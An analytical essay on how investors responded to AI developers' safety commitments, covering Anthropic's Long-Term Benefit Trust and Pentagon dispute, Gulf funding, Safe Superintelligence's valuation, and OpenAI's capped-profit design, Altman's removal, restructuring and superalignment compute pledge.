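The terms investors accepted are better evidence than their statements, because accepting terms can require them to give something up. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* traces the company's unusual board arrangement to its 2021 Series A contracts, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic redesigned the committee with corporate lawyers. When the Series C closed in 2023, Anthropic created a special Class T stock and issued it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial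 interest in the company.

Class T stock is worth very little as an investment, but it carries the right to elect and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had helped design the arrangement as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years, regardless of fundraising.

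The trustees can request information and replace directors who neglect the company's public purpose, and they receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They cannot block the release of a model or set a safety budget. Anthropic wanted them to deal with extreme events, for instance by ensuring that its leaders had reason to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else. It did not expect them to interfere in day-to-day business.

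In Hart and Zingales's terms, the Trust is a shareholder that puts a high weight (λ) on the welfare of others and that no bidder can buy out, which offers some protection against amoral drift. Outside investors gave up the prospect of electing most of the board, although Anthropic created a seat that investors in the Series C and later rounds elect.

The investors kept another protection, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The majority required grows over time. Morley and colleagues describe this as a failsafe against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

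The Trust's membership also matters because the trustees choose their own successors. The first five included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Later appointees included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, investors may have given up less for safety than the voting rules suggest.

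It's hard to say what price investors put on the control they gave up. At many successful technology companies, the founders would have kept that control anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Some investors might prefer five disinterested trustees to one very powerful founder, in which case the Trust would not lower Anthropic's valuation.

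Outside analysts were more worried. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June 2026 that being a public benefit corporation "could cause some investors to discount the stock", particularly if that status drew attention again, as it arguably had during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0, but said the prospectus could lower it to as little as 5.5 or raise it to as much as 8.5. The unknowns included whether the founders would have control and whether the Trust would keep its status.

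These were forecasts of what public investors might do. The private investors in the Series H knew about the Trust and still valued the company at $965 billion, though they might have paid more without it.

### The Gulf memo

Safety also influenced whom Anthropic would take money from. Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states. Anthropic had declined Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. In July 2025, however, Amodei told employees in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

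*WIRED* obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes parts of it. Amodei acknowledged that the investment would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. For comparison, the whole company was valued at $183 billion two months later. Anthropic has also long maintained that it must build frontier models to do effective safety research. Together, these claims imply that its safety work depends on access to capital, and that refusing Gulf money could itself set that work back.

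This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because frontier models keep getting more expensive and the next large investor will always seem necessary too. Amodei may still have been right about the choice in front of him, since a developer that runs out of money has little influence over how anyone else builds AI.

Gulf investors did put money into Anthropic's Series G in February 2026. MGX, a technology investment fund based in Abu Dhabi, co-led the round, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. The Qatar Investment Authority also took part, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic closes $30 billion Series G at $380 billion valuation* (2026).

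There is no public evidence that either fund asked Anthropic to do less safety work. The pressure came from Anthropic's need for capital and its fear of falling behind rivals that had fewer scruples about who funded them. A company can therefore weaken a principle to raise capital even if no investor asks it to.

### Was there a safety premium?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's valuation was lower relative to its revenue than OpenAI's. OpenAI is the most similar company and has a weaker reputation for safety, so if investors had paid extra for Anthropic's safety work, Anthropic's valuation should have been higher relative to its revenue than OpenAI's.

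Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was about 21 times its revenue run rate of $47 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, about 32 times its annualized second-quarter revenue of $26.8 billion. OpenAI's revenue for that quarter was $6.7 billion, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. If its revenue was lower in March than in the second quarter, the multiple was higher than 32.

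In February, OpenAI also sought a higher multiple of revenue than Anthropic received. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate was $14 billion, so its $380 billion valuation was 27 times revenue. OpenAI was then seeking a valuation of about $830 billion, according to TechBriefly. At the same multiple, OpenAI would have needed revenue of about $31 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue even in the second quarter.

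Based on the May figures, investors paid about a third less for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's. This is surprising because Anthropic's business looked better in other ways. Its revenue run rate had grown more than tenfold a year for three years. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, while OpenAI lost $12.3 billion in the second quarter alone, including stock-based pay.

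Anthropic's lower revenue multiple than OpenAI's doesn't show that investors penalized it for safety, because a one-month lag between pricing and announcement would explain almost the entire gap. Investors normally agree on a price some time before they announce a round, and Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion to $47 billion in about three months, or roughly 50% a month. If the Series H investors settled on their price a month before the announcement, when the run rate was probably about $31 billion, they paid about 31 times revenue.

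Accounting can also distort the comparison. Developers sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of what the customer pays. A developer that counts the full payment as revenue will have a lower multiple than one that counts only its own share.

An analyst would normally compare companies that are growing equally fast, to avoid mistaking investors' reward for growth for a reward for safety. But if Amodei is right that controllable models sell better, safety work causes some of the growth, and adjusting for growth would remove part of the reward the analyst is looking for. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers, a focus the company could have had without any long-term alignment research. Nobody outside the company has the data to separate the two explanations.

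Investors who disliked Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could stay away, leaving the others to set the price, which makes it harder to tell from that price whether investors valued safety. The founders' interest in safety also came with rare experience in building large models, so an investor who wanted that experience had to accept the safety mission too.

Many of these investors never chose between a safer developer and a less safe one. Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX have also invested in OpenAI, and Axios expects most institutional investors to "effectively index" the big AI companies by holding a bit of each. Buying shares in every developer shows that an investor expects AI to be profitable, but it is weak evidence of which company's safety work the investor prefers.

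Enthusiasm for AI can also move valuations quickly. Between September and November 2025, Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to about $350 billion, or from about 40 times its revenue for that year to 76 times. Some of the increase must have reflected rising sales, but the company's safety work is very unlikely to have doubled in value in two months. Valuations this volatile would hide an effect many times larger than the 1% net gain in the fire-prevention example.

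### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a useful second case because revenue growth can't explain its valuation. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, after helping to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive for a few days in November 2023. For an investor, SSI's plan was about as extreme as a safety delay can get, because the company would release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

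SSI, which had around 20 employees, nevertheless raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September. Greenoaks led the round and later co-led Anthropic's Series H. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz were also major backers of SSI.

JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, calls Sutskever himself the primary reason for these investors' interest, although the company's name and stated purpose suggest they were paying for safety. Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the modern boom in AI, and later the technology behind ChatGPT. He had also told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb", a new technical approach showing early promise.

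James Cham, a partner at the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, which had not invested in SSI, described the company as "super-high risk" with a chance to back someone who changes the world. Venture capitalists ordinarily invest for this kind of reason, because a small chance of an enormous payoff can justify the price whether or not the research makes anyone safer.

Thinking Machines Lab is a rough comparison for SSI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it without making safety its whole identity, and in July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing a product. A famous OpenAI veteran could evidently raise billions on reputation alone. SSI's higher valuation might reflect its safety mission, but Sutskever's scientific record is a simpler explanation. An unknown founder who made the same promise to put safety first would be a better test, but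 none seems to have raised billions.

*英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest $5 billion in SSI. SSI will get about ten times as much computing power, using Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia received rare access to SSI's secret research before investing, and it gained a customer that had mainly used Google's chips. Sutskever said publicly that SSI had research worth scaling up.

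余 suggests that Nvidia may also have been thinking about safety. On the day news of the investment broke, Nvidia announced an alliance with Microsoft, IBM and others to share open-source AI safety tools. The timing makes this plausible, but Nvidia has an obvious commercial reason to finance a laboratory that will use huge numbers of its chips.

SSI may now be backing away from its plan to release nothing before it reaches superintelligence. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that the company had raised $7 billion, that investors were pressing for a product, and that a first model could be close. SSI does not appear to have released one since. If it does sell a model before reaching superintelligence, it will have dropped the part of its plan that cost investors the most.

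## What did investors do when OpenAI's safety mandate threatened their returns?

Safe Superintelligence asked investors to wait a long time for a product. OpenAI made a stranger request in 2019, telling investors in writing that its mission came before their returns and could cost them their entire investment.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power to build AGI, so OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could sell stakes to investors.

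### The capped-profit design

OpenAI (2019) capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their investment. A $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor individually, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples.

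A cap on returns can make investors more careful. In the earlier example of a hurried release, investors who had reached their cap would get none of the $50 billion gain and could still lose their stake, so they should oppose the release. Investors far below their cap would favor it, like ordinary shareholders. The 100-times cap was therefore unlikely to affect anyone's behavior for years, though it may have begun to matter by 2025. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less, a valuation of $300 billion would have brought them roughly to the cap.

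The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize, even if investors got nothing.

Investors had to sign paperwork that began with a warning in a large purple box. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of OpenAI's holding companies, opens with a version of this warning, stating that the duty to the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and that the company might never make a profit. In another agreement, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

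Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 despite the threat to its returns, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had never regarded the money as a donation. Microsoft could accept an alarming warning on its shares because it also expected to make money by supplying OpenAI with computing power and selling OpenAI's technology. By March 2025 it had collected nearly $9.5 billion in revenue linked to OpenAI, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*.

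### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote on the decision. Microsoft had no board seat, and Nadella testified that the news surprised him and that the board never properly explained the decision to him.

Microsoft's strongest response was to offer Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, jobs running a new AI laboratory, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023), a *Fortune* article from the same days, reported that Nadella wanted a bigger role in governing OpenAI but would not say whether he wanted board seats.

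Accounts of Nadella's court testimony in May 2026 seem to conflict. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* report, says he acknowledged helping Altman return. Republic World reports that he denied Microsoft had pressed the board to restore Altman and said the company wanted stability. He may have meant that he never demanded Altman's return. Even without a demand, a standing offer to hire OpenAI's whole staff would have put heavy pressure on the directors.

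Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also had a say in who would replace the directors who had just fired Altman, although the charity's design gave investors no role in choosing its board. Nadella and two of his senior executives discussed candidates with Altman in a text thread, which lawyers produced at the trial. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business.

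The venture capital firms had less to offer than Microsoft, but one of them, Thrive Capital, was about to make many employees rich. It was preparing to lead a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees, at a reported valuation of $86 billion, about three times OpenAI's valuation early in the year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. According to press reports at the time, Thrive and other investors pushed for his return, and some investors asked lawyers whether they could sue the board. They had little basis for a suit because the purple box had warned them that OpenAI's mission took precedence over profit.

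*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes testimony from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman. She said the dismissal coincided with the tender offer, employees sided with Altman, Microsoft worked to restore the status quo, and the board gave in. Altman returned within five days. McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had also voted to remove him, left the board, and the share sale later went ahead.

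OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) calls it outrageous to claim that employees backed Altman for the money. Their signatures don't show why they backed him. Many admired him, and many must have thought the company would collapse without him. But they also had a lot of money at stake, and it came from investors who wanted him back.

McCauley testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. The structure protected against the usual forms of pressure, votes and lawsuits, but not against investors who could hire the staff or decline to buy employees' shares. Altman has said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure, according to California Insider.

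### Was safety the reason?

The evidence doesn't fit well with the simple story that investors stopped a safety-minded board from slowing OpenAI down. Toner said soon afterward that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", in a statement quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. She also denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the episode attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an obvious interest in that finding, but Toner had no such interest when she gave a similar account.

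Safety was among the reasons for the distrust. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior staff. Ilya Sutskever, who also voted for the removal, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He changed his mind days after the vote because he feared the removal would destroy the company.

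The directors' complaint was relevant to safety even if no particular model or budget was in dispute, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't believe what its chief executive says. But Microsoft and Thrive would probably have reacted the same way to any board that fired a successful chief executive without explaining why, so their conduct is poor evidence that they disliked safety spending. It is better evidence of what would happen to a board that tried to enforce the mission at their expense. Directors who halted a valuable product for safety reasons could expect the same threats from the same people, though they might survive them if they explained themselves better.

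### Money with a deadline

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors soon tied their funding to it. In October 2024 Thrive led a $6.6 billion round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. The investors could reportedly convert their money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The round would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

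According to Obsolete's newsletter article *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the two rounds could reportedly claw back $26.6 billion plus interest, which matches all of the first round and half of the second. By September 2025 the amount at risk from a missed year-end deadline was $19 billion, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a less reliable source. OpenAI had reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024. If it had kept its old structure, it would have had to repay billions while looking for new investors to cover its losses, and those investors would have known how badly it needed them.

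These clauses are unusually good evidence that investors penalized something, because the contracts set terms both with and without a restructuring, and the terms were much worse for OpenAI if it kept its old structure.

The old structure had several features that investors might dislike, though. Profit caps limited their gains, nonprofit control let a charity overrule them, and the whole arrangement was confusing. OpenAI emphasized the confusion in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, saying that many potential investors had declined because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and that the money it did raise was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". OpenAI was trying to persuade a regulator that restructuring was necessary, so it had reason to stress the investors who said no. The October 2024 round was reportedly oversubscribed,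 meaning investors wanted to buy more than OpenAI was selling, but other investors could still have refused.

OpenAI first planned to remove both the caps and the nonprofit's control. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation but that the nonprofit would still control it. The new plan still removed the caps, which Altman said had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI.

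This change suggests that the caps had bothered investors more than nonprofit control had. Investors got ordinary shares without caps, the nonprofit kept control, and SoftBank paid the rest of its commitment at the end of 2025. If they had been unable to accept a charity's power over safety decisions, they should have walked away or demanded a lower price. They may also have stopped worrying about nonprofit control because they had seen in 2023 how little it could do. In that case, they were tolerating a safety mandate that they did not expect anyone to use.

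In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, offered $97.4 billion for control of the nonprofit. OpenAI called the offer a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. The nonprofit's board could reject the offer without asking investors, and a charity's board is not subject to the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe among small shareholders.

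### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, brought about the May reversal. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI gave up its first plan after "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. OpenAI attributed the decision to discussions with both offices and with civic leaders.

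On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalization, which converted capped-profit stakes into ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) values the Foundation's stake at $130 billion at the time, which implies that the company was worth about $500 billion and Microsoft's stake about $135 billion. On paper, Microsoft had made about ten times its money. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

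The Foundation's gain is harder to judge. When investors' returns were capped, it was entitled to everything above the caps. That could have been most of the company's value if OpenAI succeeded at building AGI, but nothing if it did only moderately well. The Foundation now holds a share of the company whatever the outcome. If AGI proves to be worth many trillions of dollars, the Foundation will have given up a great deal to investors.

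The attorneys general obtained safety conditions in exchange for not objecting. Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance stockholders' financial interests against its mission, but on "safety and security issues" OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says that this rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, and applies it to both the company's board and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

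That committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee is part of the nonprofit, and its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on its board. Only the nonprofit's board can appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI must also give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission.

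On paper, OpenAI's investors are now in a weaker position on safety decisions than the stockholders of almost any other large company. If directors delayed a model for safety reasons and the share price halved, they would not be allowed to reverse the decision because of the loss. But someone has to decide whether an issue concerns safety, and most releases involve both safety and money. A board that wants to consider profits could call a launch date a product decision.

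The mission itself can also give directors a reason to weigh financial considerations. OpenAI's Charter, which the attorneys general kept in force, states that to be effective the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". A director could argue that a long delay would harm humanity by driving away capital and letting a careless rival take the lead. OpenAI made much the same argument for restructuring in its letter to Bonta, and Amodei reasoned similarly about Gulf money. This reasoning is hard to refute in any single case.

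Some of the people who enforce the rule are also constrained by it. The nonprofit had a year after the recapitalization to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board, but the others could serve on both. Directors who do so must attend annual training on their duties to each, which is unlikely to remove the conflict. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* quotes experts and advocates who saw many ways the company could end up in control.

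Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal. It called the rule on safety decisions the most important concession, but still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. This verdict seems reasonable. Investors bargained for a simpler company with no limit on their profits and got it. The safety conditions exist because two public officials used their power to block the deal as leverage, and no investor is known to have asked for them.

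### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had asked the courts to go further and undo the restructuring. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity," and later amended the suit to accuse Microsoft of helping them. He sought about $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, missing the three-year limit for breach of charitable trust and the two-year limit for unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust part of the case remained open, according to SFist.

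The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's investors had helped it abandon its mission. It showed that people who want to enforce such a mission in court must act early, before they can know how the company will turn out. Musk was also poorly placed to bring the case, because he ran a competitor and OpenAI presented evidence that he had agreed in 2018 that it would probably need a for-profit arm. The result removed a risk for investors. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said it took "a worst-case scenario off the table".

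### The superalignment pledge

The trial mostly concerned who controlled OpenAI. A better measure of what happened to its long-term alignment research is a promise about computing power.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI's computing power was growing fast, so this fixed amount would be a shrinking share of the total. If capacity doubled every year, the share would fall to 10% after one year and 1.25% after four. That would still have been an unusually large budget for research that no customer was paying for.

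*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and had never given it close to the promised 20%. Sutskever and Leike had both resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get the computing it needed. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

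The deadlines attached to the October 2024 round and SoftBank's later commitment cannot have caused the superalignment team's shortage of computing, because OpenAI had disbanded the team five months before the round and almost a year before the commitment. There is also no public record of an investor asking OpenAI to cut alignment research, and investors may not have known how much computing the team was receiving.

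Product competition explains more than investor pressure does. ChatGPT had become very popular only months before the pledge, and Google was racing to catch up. Chips used for alignment experiments could not also serve customers or train the next model. A company without outside investors would have faced the same choice, and might have been even more reluctant to divert chips from paying customers, who would have been its only source of money.

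Internal disputes mattered as well. Sutskever, the team's most powerful supporter, lost his board seat and much of his influence after voting to remove Altman. Leike described long-running disagreements with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. The reported refusals seem to have begun before the November crisis, so the crisis probably worsened an existing problem.

Investors still contributed indirectly to the team's failure. They paid for OpenAI's growth from a research laboratory of about 100 people into a consumer business, and Microsoft supplied the computing, expecting to sell the results. Toner testified that safety had a lower priority once OpenAI had a for-profit arm, according to Courthouse News. When investors and Microsoft helped bring Altman back, they also strengthened the executives who decided how to divide the chips. Competition for customers seems to deserve most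 of the blame, and investors seem responsible mainly for making OpenAI a company with so many customers to compete for.

OpenAI disputes that its commitment to safety declined. After Leike's criticism, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was spreading alignment work across its research groups instead of keeping it in one team. In its 2025 letter to Bonta, it claimed to have led the industry in safety practices since its founding and said its commitment to safety "grows stronger" as AI accelerates. Its pauses in training in 2026 give that claim some support. But pauses and tests before release mostly concern models that OpenAI is about to sell, while the superalignment team was working on systems that did not exist yet.

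The attorneys general's conditions would probably not have protected OpenAI's alignment research. They let a committee stop a dangerous release but set no minimum for alignment research, so a board could obey every condition and still give that research 1% of the company's chips.

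## How did private investors respond when safety decisions cost revenue?

OpenAI's investors may never have known how little computing power the superalignment team received. In 2026, however, the press reported the costs of several safety decisions by developers, and each time the company soon asked investors for more money.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and Claude became the only large language model that the military could use in classified settings, according to Mint's *‘Woke’ AI spat escalates between Pentagon and Anthropic*. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

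According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Amodei thought that AI was not yet good enough to control weapons by itself, and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with the technology. The limit on weapons is clearly a safety restriction. The limit on surveillance has more to do with civil liberties, but investors had to accept both.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for foreign adversaries. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. Axios pointed out that,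 taken literally, this ban would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

The military contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the designation threatened much more. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue if customers stopped using Claude just for their Pentagon work, and "multiple billions" if many of them avoided Anthropic altogether (quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*).

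Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* reports that more than 100 worried business customers had contacted Anthropic by early March. The dispute had led one financial technology company to cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, and had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. Anthropic's executives had a reason to stress the harm because the company was asking a judge to act quickly, but these examples are specific enough that they are probably accurate.

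The refusal also won Anthropic customers. Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and more than a million people a day were signing up, according to *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling* (Newcomer, Weber and colleagues, 2026). However, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from companies rather than consumers.

### Private lobbying and public silence

Seven people told Reuters that some of Anthropic's investors feared its dispute with the Pentagon over AI safeguards could devastate its business, and that they tried to calm the dispute (*Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards*). Amodei discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ, which had led two of Anthropic's 2025 rounds, contacted its executives, and other investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. The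 investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Claude at every Pentagon contractor.

In these conversations the investors repeated their support for Anthropic. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized Pentagon officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some also thought he could not give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. The investors in this account wanted Anthropic to get along with the Pentagon, not necessarily to drop its limits, though a settlement might have required some concession.

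Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position in the Pentagon dispute. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. He did not expect much financial harm from losing what was "really just one contract". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company on balance, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help.

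Hable's remark is a rare case of an investor accepting a possible loss on principle. But an investor who expects to make money anyway gives up little by saying this, and the firms that spoke on the record are small. Anthropic had more than 200 investors, and a few large ones mattered far more than the rest.

The large investors said very little in public. Amazon's Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon had good reason to want Anthropic to do well, since Anthropic is the largest user of its Trainium AI chips. But Amazon's cloud business also provided Claude on classified government systems, so openly opposing the Pentagon could have hurt Amazon as a supplier.

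Investors' silence isn't good evidence that they disapproved, since one told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. An industry group that includes Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI did object to the use of such designations in contract disputes, but its letter did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026).

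Microsoft went further and asked the court to temporarily block the government's moves. Its arguments, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake*, concerned delays to military technology contracts and the cost to suppliers of removing Claude from their products. Microsoft is one of those suppliers, so it might have filed the same brief even if it owned no Anthropic shares.

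In early March Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had attacked both the administration and OpenAI. Anthropic also offered to keep supplying its models to the military. It then sued the government and kept both limits. The more sympathetic investors had wanted roughly this, a more conciliatory tone with no change in policy. They may have influenced the apology, but the leak had embarrassed the company so badly that Amodei might well have apologized anyway.

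### Investors who refused to buy

Refusing to invest can cost a fund more than lobbying does, because the fund gives up a possible profit. 1789 Capital, a pro-Trump venture firm where one of Trump's sons is a partner, considered investing at least $100 million in Anthropic's Series G but decided against it. Mint reports that the firm objected to Anthropic's leaders criticizing Trump, to the former Biden officials on the company's staff and to its lobbying for AI regulation.

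Only the last of these has much to do with safety, and the firm made its decision before the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The refusal had no visible effect on Anthropic, which raised the full $30 billion from other investors.

Earlier refusals are better evidence that some investors penalized safety. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they feared that its unusual structure and its emphasis on safety over commercialization made it a bad investment. The firms gave this reason themselves, and they acted on it when Anthropic was small enough to need their money. Their refusals presumably made Anthropic's fundraising slower or more expensive, though it is impossible to say by how much.

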